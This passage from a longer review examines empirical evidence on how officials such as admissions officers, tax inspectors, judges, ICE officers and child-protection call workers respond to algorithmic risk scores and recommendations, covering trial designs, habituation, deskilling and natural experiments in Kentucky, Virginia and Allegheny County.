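All these trials compared a score with no score. A trial at a selective American university, which received 19,545 applications in the 2022 round, tested whether it matters *which* score a decision-maker sees. Although admissions officers are not government officials, their work is closely comparable. They are trained staff with heavy caseloads who read files and use wide discretion, but they fill a limited number of places instead of applying a legal test to each person.

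Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10 for the predicted chance of admission, and a random draw decided which model's score the officers saw. They chose this design because the most direct experiment, raising some applicants' scores and lowering others', would have knowingly harmed real people. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

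This design measures algorithmic sensitivity, which is the change in the chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees the higher score instead of the lower one for the same person:

algorithmic sensitivity = share admitted if officers see the higher score − share admitted if they see the lower score.

The researchers estimated sensitivity by comparing averages across the randomly assigned groups. Like the agreement rate, it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. It does not show whether officers benefit from having a score at all, because everyone in the trial had one. Low sensitivity is not always good, since an official who ignored an excellent prediction would also have a sensitivity of zero.

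Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated sensitivity of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. Applicants with higher scores were still admitted more often, mostly because the officers' decisions and the models' scores were based on the same school records.

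The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The admission rate was so low that an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

The results for larger gaps are also less reassuring than the article suggests. Lee and colleagues report inconsistent effects by size of gap, but their breakdown reverses the signs for applicants to whom the first model gave the higher score. Combining the published admission rates with the correct signs gives this approximate pattern:

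| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 to 6 points | 7,875 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

The 1.1-point difference in the second row is larger than chance would usually produce. But nobody planned this grouping in advance, and the effect does not grow steadily with the gap between scores. When the scores were five points apart, applicants did worse with the higher one. The trial rules out heavy dependence on the score, but the score may have had a modest influence when the models disagreed substantially.

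### Tax audits that inspectors did not choose

In some agencies, software selects the cases and officials handle them. Tax inspectors in Senegal have traditionally had wide discretion over which firms to audit. According to *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), this discretion lets them use informal knowledge of firms but also leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption.

*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which inspectors chose half of the audits in a country's annual programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half, and compares the yield of the two. The two methods picked different firms by design, so the trial compares methods of selection rather than the same firm with and without advice.

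*Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the algorithm had selected. Those audits detected 47% less evasion than the ones inspectors chose, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, September 2025), put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%.

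It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from poor case selection and how much from resistance by inspectors, who may have put less effort into cases they had not chosen. IGC, an economic growth research centre, calls implementation the main bottleneck. Brockmeyer and colleagues give more weight to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and poor data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that a better formula would not have solved the problem.

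Managers' knowledge also proved useful in a trial in Peruvian environmental enforcement. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report that when software assigned cases to analysts in place of managers, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers had been matching complex cases with experienced analysts, and the software ended that matching. The researchers also randomly added suggested completion dates to some cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. The dates helped analysts organise their work and still let managers choose who handled each case.

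Officials do not always have such knowledge. In a separate Senegalese trial, reported in *Discretion vs. Algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2023) randomly assigned neighbourhoods to methods of valuing property for tax that gave officials more or less discretion. They compared the resulting valuations with market values from licensed assessors. The 2026 version of the study, *Discretion versus algorithms*, attributes the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. An inspector may know which local firms hide their sales without knowing what every house in a neighbourhood would sell for. For a given tax bill, taxpayers did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision.

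## Why effects change as officials keep using a system

When a trial randomises cases, the same officials often decide cases with and without advice. What the Dane County judge learned from one printout could influence later cases, including those without a printout. A county deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to know how judges would behave with a printout in every case, but the judge in the trial had one in only some cases.

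Learning can distort the result if officials apply what they learned from the tool to cases without advice. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, for example, teams whose members changed daily handled families from both groups, so a habit learned from the score could have helped the control group too. The trial would then understate the score's effect.

Officials may also change how they respond to the advice itself as they see more of it.

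### The assumption of independent cases

Researchers who randomise cases usually assume that an official's decision in one case does not depend on whether the official saw advice in earlier cases. Statisticians call this non-interference, and it is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that non-interference is doubtful for judges because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half of all cases might ignore the scores to avoid deciding cases by two different methods.

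In their model, a judge has a default decision for each case. If the tool recommends the same decision, nothing changes. If it recommends a different one, the judge follows it with some probability, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. Earlier research mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on past cases, in three alternative models:

| Model | How responsiveness changes | Result of randomising half the cases, compared with full adoption |
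|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw advice | Understates the effect |
| Limited capacity | Falls with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a high-risk prediction | Overstates the effect |
| Low trust | Falls with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a prediction that proved wrong | Overstates the effect |

Each model violates the assumption that cases are independent, because two judges who see the same advice about the same defendant can respond differently if their past cases differed.

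This invented example shows how limited capacity can make a trial overstate the effect of full adoption. A tool gives a high-risk warning and recommends detention in 40% of cases, while a judge alone would detain in 30%. At first the judge follows the tool in 40% of disagreements, but this rate falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point of cases that come with a warning. In a trial that shows advice in half the cases, the judge sees warnings in 20% of cases and follows the tool in 30% of disagreements. Detention in the assisted cases rises by 3 points (30% of the 10-point gap between the tool and the judge). With full adoption, the judge sees warnings in 40% of cases and follows the tool in 20% of disagreements, so detention rises by 2 points.

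Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence on limited capacity is mixed, since some overloaded people rely on advice more heavily to save effort. The low-trust model applies more narrowly because it requires officials to learn that a prediction was wrong before they decide the next case, and bail judges seldom do. A defendant can miss a hearing only if the judge released them, and the hearing may be weeks after the decision. The model suits a doctor who soon sees whether a patient has an infection.

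### Why a test for spillover can miss it

Imai and colleagues tested the Dane County data for spillover between cases and found no statistically significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected judges responding to the overall share of their cases that come with advice. The test checks whether the order of assisted and unassisted cases matters while holding that share fixed. It might detect a judge who was still thinking about the previous defendant's score. But a judge who responds to the overall share would behave much the same whatever the order, because the share settles near one half after enough cases. To detect this influence, researchers need officials who see advice at different rates.

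Raji and Liu simulated such a comparison by assigning the Dane County cases to invented judges. In one version, two judges each saw advice in half their cases. In another, one judge always saw it and the other never did. Changing these exposure rates altered the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The invented judges followed Raji and Liu's rules, so the simulation shows how much the estimates could change if the exposure model were correct. It is not evidence that the real judge behaved this way.

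### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the changes directly by comparing an official's results at the same point in time under different histories of using the tool. *Y*(earlier, now) is the average result, such as the share of correct decisions, with 1 for advice and 0 for no advice. For example, *Y*(0, 1) is the average result when officials see advice now for the first time.

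| Effect | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | What difference does it make to have advice in every case rather than in none? |
| Immediate, δ | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | What happens the first time an official sees advice? |
| Habituation, Δ | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | How does a regular user's response to advice differ from a first-time user's? |
| Skilling, λ | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | How do former users decide without advice, compared with people who never had it? |

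Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels out *Y*(0, 1):

δ + Δ = [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)] + [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)] = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) = τ.

The global effect is the immediate effect plus habituation. A small global effect can mean that the tool never made much difference, or that a large initial effect has worn off.

Suppose that officials get 70% of cases right without a tool, 76% when they first use it and 72% once they are used to it. The immediate effect is +6 points, habituation is −4 and the global effect is +2. An agency that knew only the global effect might replace the software, even though it helped a good deal at first and the problem lies in how officials came to use it. They may have started to accept its recommendations without checking them, or grown tired of it and stopped reading them. The agreement rate can help distinguish these explanations, since it would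 rise in the first case and fall in the second. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the officials. Possible remedies include refresher training and showing advice only where it is likely to help.

The immediate effect can also be negative and the habituation effect positive. If accuracy falls from 70% to 66% when officials first use the tool, then rises to 74% with continued use, the immediate effect is −4 percentage points, habituation is +8 and the global effect is +4. A short pilot would make this tool look harmful. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that officials practise in realistic training sessions before using such a tool on live cases, or that designers make it easier to learn.

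Effects can also change for reasons unrelated to repeated use. Officials gain general experience, the mix of cases shifts, or a shortage of jail places limits what judges can do. Any of these could change the effect of advice even on an official seeing it for the first time. A decline in the use of risk scores over time, like the one among judges in Virginia, could come from habituation or from these other changes. Separating these explanations requires a group of officials who start using the tool later than others.

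### Growing reliance, with numbers

Wang and Baiocchi model three ways in which officials might adapt. In their model of automation bias, officials agree with the tool more often the more they have used it. Suppose that officials agree with the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when they cannot see it. Seeing the recommendation for the first time adds 5 percentage points, and full exposure adds up to 15 more. Then

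agreement when officials see the advice = 70 + 5 + 15 × exposure,

where exposure is an average over past cases that gives recent ones more weight. It runs from 0 for somebody who has never seen advice to 1 for somebody who has long seen it in every case.

| Situation | Exposure | Agreement with advice | Agreement without advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 0 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
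| Long trial with half the cases assisted | 0.5 | 82.5% | 70% | 12.5 points |
| Full adoption | 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

The trial correctly measures the effect of showing officials advice in half their cases, but it understates the effect of full adoption by more than a third. Adding more cases would not correct this, because officials would still see advice in only about half of them.

A short trial would miss even more, because exposure takes time to build up. If each new case makes up a tenth of the exposure measure, a trial with 28 cases per official would show an average difference of only about 10 points.

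The same trial also gives a misleading estimate of how the tool affects accuracy. If the tool is right in 80% of cases and officials are equally ready to follow its good and bad recommendations, full adoption would raise the share of correct decisions from 62% to 74%. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, but the trial would show a gain of only 7.5. The share of all cases in which officials agree with a wrong recommendation would rise from 14% to 18% under full adoption, but the trial estimate would be 16.5%. An agency relying on the trial would therefore underestimate both the benefit of the tool and the number of bad recommendations its staff would accept.

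The direction of the error depends on how officials adapt. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, officials follow the tool less after seeing it make mistakes, so a trial with half the cases assisted overstates the long-run benefit. The error is largest for a tool that is right 75% of the time. Officials see fewer mistakes from a more accurate tool, so they are less likely to stop following it, and following a tool barely better than guessing makes little difference. In the third model, officials gradually learn to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the trial understates the benefit. Researchers cannot apply a standard correction to an old trial unless they know how its officials adapted.

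### Staggered starts and staggered withdrawals

The simplest solution is to randomise officials, giving some the advice in every case and others in none. This measures the global effect, and researchers can see how it develops by comparing early cases with late ones. But it cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation, because after the first case every official who gets advice has seen it before. It cannot measure the skilling effect either, because no official decides cases without the tool after having used it.

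Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge design adds officials who start using the tool at different times and officials who lose it at different times. With four cases per official, it has eight groups:

| Group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never | None | None | None | None |
| Start at case 2 | None | Advice | Advice | Advice |
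| Start at case 3 | None | None | Advice | Advice |
| Start at case 4 | None | None | None | Advice |
| Stop at case 2 | Advice | None | None | None |
| Stop at case 3 | Advice | Advice | None | None |
| Stop at case 4 | Advice | Advice | Advice | None |

At case 3, researchers can estimate all four effects by comparing group averages:

- **Global:** officials who have had advice in all three cases, against those who have had none
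- **Immediate:** officials who start at case 3, against those who have had none
- **Habituation:** officials who have had advice in all three cases, against those who start at case 3
- **Skilling:** officials who stop at case 3, against those who have had no advice

Every comparison is between cases at the same point in the trial, so general experience and outside events affect both sides equally. A working agency would probably measure time in months rather than single cases, so the "immediate" effect would include the effect of whatever officials learned during their first month.

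This design needs a larger sample because it has twice as many groups as time points, and each comparison uses only some of the groups. Wang and Baiocchi derive an allocation that minimises the worst-case error across all four effects. With four time points and 100 officials, their formula leaves about 33 officials for estimating the global effect at the last time point. A trial that gave half the officials the tool would use all 100. The estimate of the skilling effect at case 3 would depend on about nine officials who had just lost the tool.

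With few officials, a trial that randomises individual cases, though biased, can estimate the global effect more accurately than the double wedge. Wang and Baiocchi compared the two designs in simulations of growing automation bias. The double wedge became more accurate at roughly 175 officials when full exposure added 20 points to agreement, at about 830 when it added 10 points, and at about 3,700 when it added 5. The Colorado trial involved about 170 workers and the Swiss job-centre trial 283 caseworkers. Agencies of that size would benefit from the double wedge if they expected behaviour to change a lot, or if they wanted to know about habituation or lost skills, which a trial that randomises cases cannot measure without further assumptions.

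Officials also influence each other. A caseworker who still has the tool may tell a colleague who no longer has it what the score would probably be. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites when this is likely. In the Colorado county, randomising individual workers would have been awkward because each team would have included people with different histories of using the score.

### What 274 trials measured

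Few researchers have studied these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some participants used the algorithm more than once. Only 51 trials, or 19%, examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after participants lost access.

Of the trials, 149 were in medicine and 62 used general or abstract tasks. The other 63 covered eight fields, including the public sector and criminal justice, for which Wang and Baiocchi do not give separate counts. Their list includes the Dane County and Colorado trials and the chatbot experiment with SNAP caseworkers. Three quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used vignettes, and the median number of decisions per participant was 28. A busy bail judge could make 28 decisions in a day or two, so most of these trials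 could not have shown what happens after months of use.

In this quick review, Elicit, an AI research tool, searched for and screened the studies, and one researcher checked the data it extracted. The researcher changed Elicit's answer on repeated use for 36 trials, in 22 cases because Elicit had missed an analysis of it. The figure of 51 could therefore be somewhat off, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion that most trials did not analyse repeated use.

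### Skills after a tool is withdrawn

If the skilling effect is negative, officials decide worse without the tool than they would have if they had never used it. Researchers call this deskilling. The effect can also be positive. For example, child protection workers who have seen hundreds of scores might learn which family histories deserve attention, and remember this after the agency switches the software off.

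The argument that AI deskills caseworkers still rests on analogy. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers could gradually hand over critical tasks to a capable AI assistant and lose their skills through lack of practice. It draws on research about other kinds of work and does not measure caseworkers' skills.

The best-known field evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI.

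Critics have given several reasons for caution. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although a loss of skill would be expected to lower both. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it did not measure the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it.

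According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. By analogy, caseworkers might still complete a form correctly but become worse at noticing that a file contradicts itself. An agency could test for this by withdrawing the tool from randomly chosen staff for a week and giving them files with planted contradictions. For comparison, colleagues who had never used the tool would need to review the same files, so the agency would have to keep some staff off the system from the start.

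## Policy changes, score thresholds and system errors as natural experiments

Agencies seldom give or withdraw algorithmic advice at random, but a rule change, a score threshold or a system error can leave some cases with a recommendation and similar cases without one. Such a natural experiment can cover a whole state for years, and the officials usually don't know that anyone will study their decisions. But researchers have to argue that the two sets of cases are comparable.

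### Three designs

Suppose that a court introduces a recommendation for some defendants and not for others. A difference-in-differences study compares how decisions changed in the two groups:

effect = change among cases that gained the recommendation − change among cases that did not.

The subtraction removes anything that affected all defendants equally, such as an overcrowded jail. The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that decisions in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can check whether decisions in the two groups moved together before the policy, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

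Regression discontinuity measures the effect of a recommendation by comparing decisions just below and just above a score cut-off. If software recommends release for scores up to 13, a defendant who scores 13 is much like one who scores 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. The method works if nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off and nobody adjusts scores to push people across it. The result applies only to cases close to the cut-off.

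Often something else does change at the cut-off. Defendants just above it may carry the label "high risk", for example, which could affect a judge even without a recommendation. If the label existed before the recommendation did, researchers can measure the gap at the cut-off in both periods and subtract one from the other. This is a difference-in-discontinuities design. In an invented court, the figures might be:

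| | Lenient decisions just below the cut-off | Lenient decisions just above the cut-off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| After the policy | 44% | 28% | 16 points |

The effect of the recommendation is 16 − 4, or 12 percentage points. An analyst with only the later records would have reported 16 points. The subtraction removes the effects of the label and any other differences at the cut-off only if those effects are the same in both periods.

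### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Albright used all three designs to study the Kentucky reform. The state had been scoring defendants since long before 2011. A court employee answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each defendant, added up the points and converted the total, from 0 to 24, into a low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24) level. The employee then phoned a judge to describe the case and could mention the level but not the exact score.

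On 8 June 2011, a new law added the recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override it by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The legislature was asking for a large change, because about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail (release without a money condition) to only 32%. The recommendation applied to scores below 14, whereas one that matched existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4.

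Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% from the initial 31%. The rate for high-risk defendants barely changed.

The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the law, but Albright could check less than three months of earlier decisions because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula in March 2011. The roughly 150-page law also made many other changes. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have altered the mix of defendants reaching a judge, so Albright left those offences out of the analysis.

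A harder problem was that the law also required employees to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 50% could come from judges hearing the levels for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright compared the gaps in lenient bail at both of the tool's cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference | What differs across the cut-off after the law |
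|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points | The level |
| Between moderate and high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points | The level and the recommendation |

Defendants just above the higher cut-off were also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction, but this difference was just as large before the law, so subtracting the pre-law difference removes it.

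The gap at the lower cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). At the higher cut-off, then, the label "moderate" instead of "high" was new information in about a fifth of cases. The label's full effect there could be at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), so the new information explains at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, so Albright describes this as an increase of 30–40% for marginal cases.

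In absolute terms, about five or six more marginal defendants in every hundred avoided money bail. The range is also less certain than it looks, because it was calculated as if the 80% were exact, although the 2-point difference behind that figure is not statistically significant.

Albright's other check used defendants charged with a misdemeanour who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges could see at once that these people were low-risk, so the risk level should have given them no new information. Yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too, from 66%. This is good evidence that the recommendation itself affected decisions, even far from the cut-off. The estimate still assumes parallel trends between people with no record and high-risk defendants, who are very different groups.

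### Information or blame

A recommendation that follows mechanically from a risk level gives no new information to a judge who already knows the level. If advice works only by improving predictions, the Kentucky recommendation should not have changed judges' decisions. Albright suggests instead that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, meaning the blame they could expect for a visible mistake.

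Releasing somebody who then commits a crime is a visible mistake, while detaining a harmless person is not. In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention.

Suppose that half of the defendants given money bail would stay in jail, and that the judge considers the blame for one new offence five times as bad as one detention. The judge sets money bail when the risk of a new offence exceeds 10% (0.5 ÷ 5). If the recommendation halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the threshold rises to 20% (0.5 ÷ 2.5). Defendants with a risk of 15% now receive lenient bail, although the judge's opinion of them has not changed.

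The model predicts more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones, as happened in Kentucky. This result is strong evidence against the theory that only information matters, but weaker evidence for blame in particular, since other motives would produce the same pattern. Judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website is worded more broadly, describing the results as consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions". A sharper test would compare judges who had more to fear from criticism, such as those facing a contested election, with judges who had less, such as those about to retire.

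### What happened to the Kentucky effect later

The law professor Megan Stevenson had studied the same reform earlier in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. The study didn't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the rest of the reform. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Bail decisions can change more than release rates because some defendants pay money bail and go home. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased. The reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson accounted for different regional trends.

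The Intercept (2020) reports from Stevenson's study that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they do not cover most of this decline.

Judges may have returned to old habits, as Stevenson believes, but Kentucky also replaced its tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. Because the law applied to every judge from the same day, researchers have no group of judges who started later that could help separate these explanations. Stevenson's and Albright's results are compatible, because a recommendation can have a large effect on decisions in its first two years and a much smaller one after five.

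### Sentencing advice in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for non-violent felony sentencing statewide in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines otherwise recommended jail or prison. For the lowest-risk quarter, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter sentence in a local jail, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

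In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Age, race, earlier convictions and the guideline sentence showed no jump at the cut-off, which suggests that court staff were not manipulating scores.

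A gap like this could mean that judges became more lenient towards people with the recommendation, harsher towards people without it, or both. Stevenson and Doleac therefore also used a difference-in-differences design to compare eligible defendants with other people convicted of felonies before and after July 2002. They found no net change in the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. The tool was meant to keep people out of prison, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

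Relying on cut-offs alone can mislead officials about the overall effect of advice. In Virginia, cases near the cut-off correctly showed that the advice affected sentencing, but multiplying that effect by the number of recommendations would have predicted a fall in incarceration that did not happen.

Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of cases. Stevenson and Doleac's 2023 appendix shows who received shorter or longer sentences than others with the same risk score and guideline sentence. Converting their estimates into percentages gives these approximate differences:

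| Defendants | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

The leniency towards young people conflicts with the score, which added 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long considered them less to blame for what they do, so this is another example of the omitted-payoff problem. The longer sentences for black defendants have no such justification in sentencing law, although they could partly reflect facts missing from the data. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where it had the most influence.

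Reallocating prison time towards high-risk people did not detectably reduce crime, although in theory it should have. The 2019 version reports a small increase, of about one percentage point, in new felony convictions within three years. An estimate in the 2023 appendix is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.8, so a large improvement is very unlikely. The tool had little scope to reduce crime because it predicted only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built scored only 0.59.

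The judges' discretion also limited the gains and the harm. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. In their earlier simulations, full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older ones, compared with the actual increase of 4 points.

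Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Individual judges differ widely, which averages do not show. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes to it.

Two features of the system complicate the results. Around nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often after negotiation, so prosecutors made some of the decisions attributed to judges. Staff also completed the assessment in only about 70% of the cases that seemed eligible, and less often when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence, so the cut-off comparison covers only the people who received a score.

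Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders provides some support for the blame explanation. It could only recommend longer sentences, by raising the top of the guideline range for people with high scores, but sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall after it was introduced in 2001. The tool ranked offenders against each other without giving any probability of reoffending, so judges are unlikely to have learned from it that sex offenders in general were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame for being lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on release featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. Several judges had described this fear of blame to them in interviews. The evidence is tentative because few people in the data had committed sex offences.

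### Immigration detention without a release option

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed a lenient recommendation, whereas Kentucky added one. ICE officers use software that rates the flight risk and danger of immigrants facing deportation, and a supervisor reviews each officer's decision. Until 5 June 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After that date, it never recommended release. Defense One (2018) quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying it made the change to align the process with a presidential order on immigration enforcement.

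In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the change, using a regression discontinuity with the date as the cut-off. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, even though the software now recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended for release. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release.

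ICE officers had always overridden the software mostly in one direction. Hausman reports that they had rejected well over half of its release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Virginia's judges departed from their tool in both directions. ICE officers answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence, so the results may reflect hierarchy as much as software. They still show that an agency can change policy by editing a program, without announcing a new rule.

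A design based on a date requires that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, but here ICE also altered the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. Hausman's estimate covers all of these changes together, and he says he cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations.

The officers may also have influenced the software. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) examined records from ICE's New York office. Among immigrants rated a low risk to public safety, the share of recommendations that supervisors overrode rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. The share fell quickly in June, when the new version arrived. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make it agree with staff.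 *The Human Factor*, an article on the same tool, also reports that contextual factors influenced how the agency edited the algorithm.

In New York, the software had moved towards what supervisors were already doing, so the falling override rate alone does not show that staff had come to trust the software or defer to it. This does not explain away the sudden national fall in releases that Hausman found, but it is too simple to say that the algorithm changed the officers.

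### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

These policy changes cannot show whether officials follow wrong advice, because nobody knows which recommendations were mistaken. A system fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to showing this. Call workers at the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the agency would later remove a child from home or that somebody would report the family again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the software flagged the case as a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

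The county later discovered that its live system had been entering zeros for some facts about families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Most were the same as or close to the displayed scores, but some differed enough to add or remove a mandatory flag.

The tool had certainly changed decisions. Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but among reports that deserved a mandatory flag the share rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow it blindly, though:

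| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Reports with a mandatory flag displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low but less good at noticing when it was too high, and they clearly discounted inflated scores only at the top of the scale. In automation bias terms, they avoided many errors of omission but fewer errors of commission.

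Workers would have investigated some of those families anyway, so the 57% is not a rate of over-reliance. The recalculated score is only what the software would have displayed without the fault, which is not necessarily the right answer. In the comparison among reports with displayed scores of 11–15, the families whose scores were too low had more worrying histories, so workers would have produced much the same pattern even if they had never looked at the score.

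A better comparison holds the correct score fixed. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, workers investigated a roughly constant share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, so the errors seem not to have affected their decisions. This makes the rise from 58% to 71% harder to explain. If workers could recognise these cases without the right score, it is unclear why they investigated fewer of them before the launch. Perhaps the launch encouraged everyone to read family histories more carefully. Large errors were also uncommon, and the families they affected may have differed from others in ways the score does not capture.

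Human errors can also serve as natural experiments. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland and found that the errors affected sentences. As De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the results, judges were more willing to follow mistakenly low recommendations for violent offenders than mistakenly high ones. The Allegheny workers erred on the side of investigating, while the Maryland judges erred on the side of leniency, so officials do not always prefer the harsher option when advice is wrong.

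De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the Allegheny workers coped well because they could still open the original records, which contained the missing facts. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The data end in December 2017 and do not show whether workers hired after August 2016 would have noticed the same errors.

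## Whether officials' overrides improve on the recommendation

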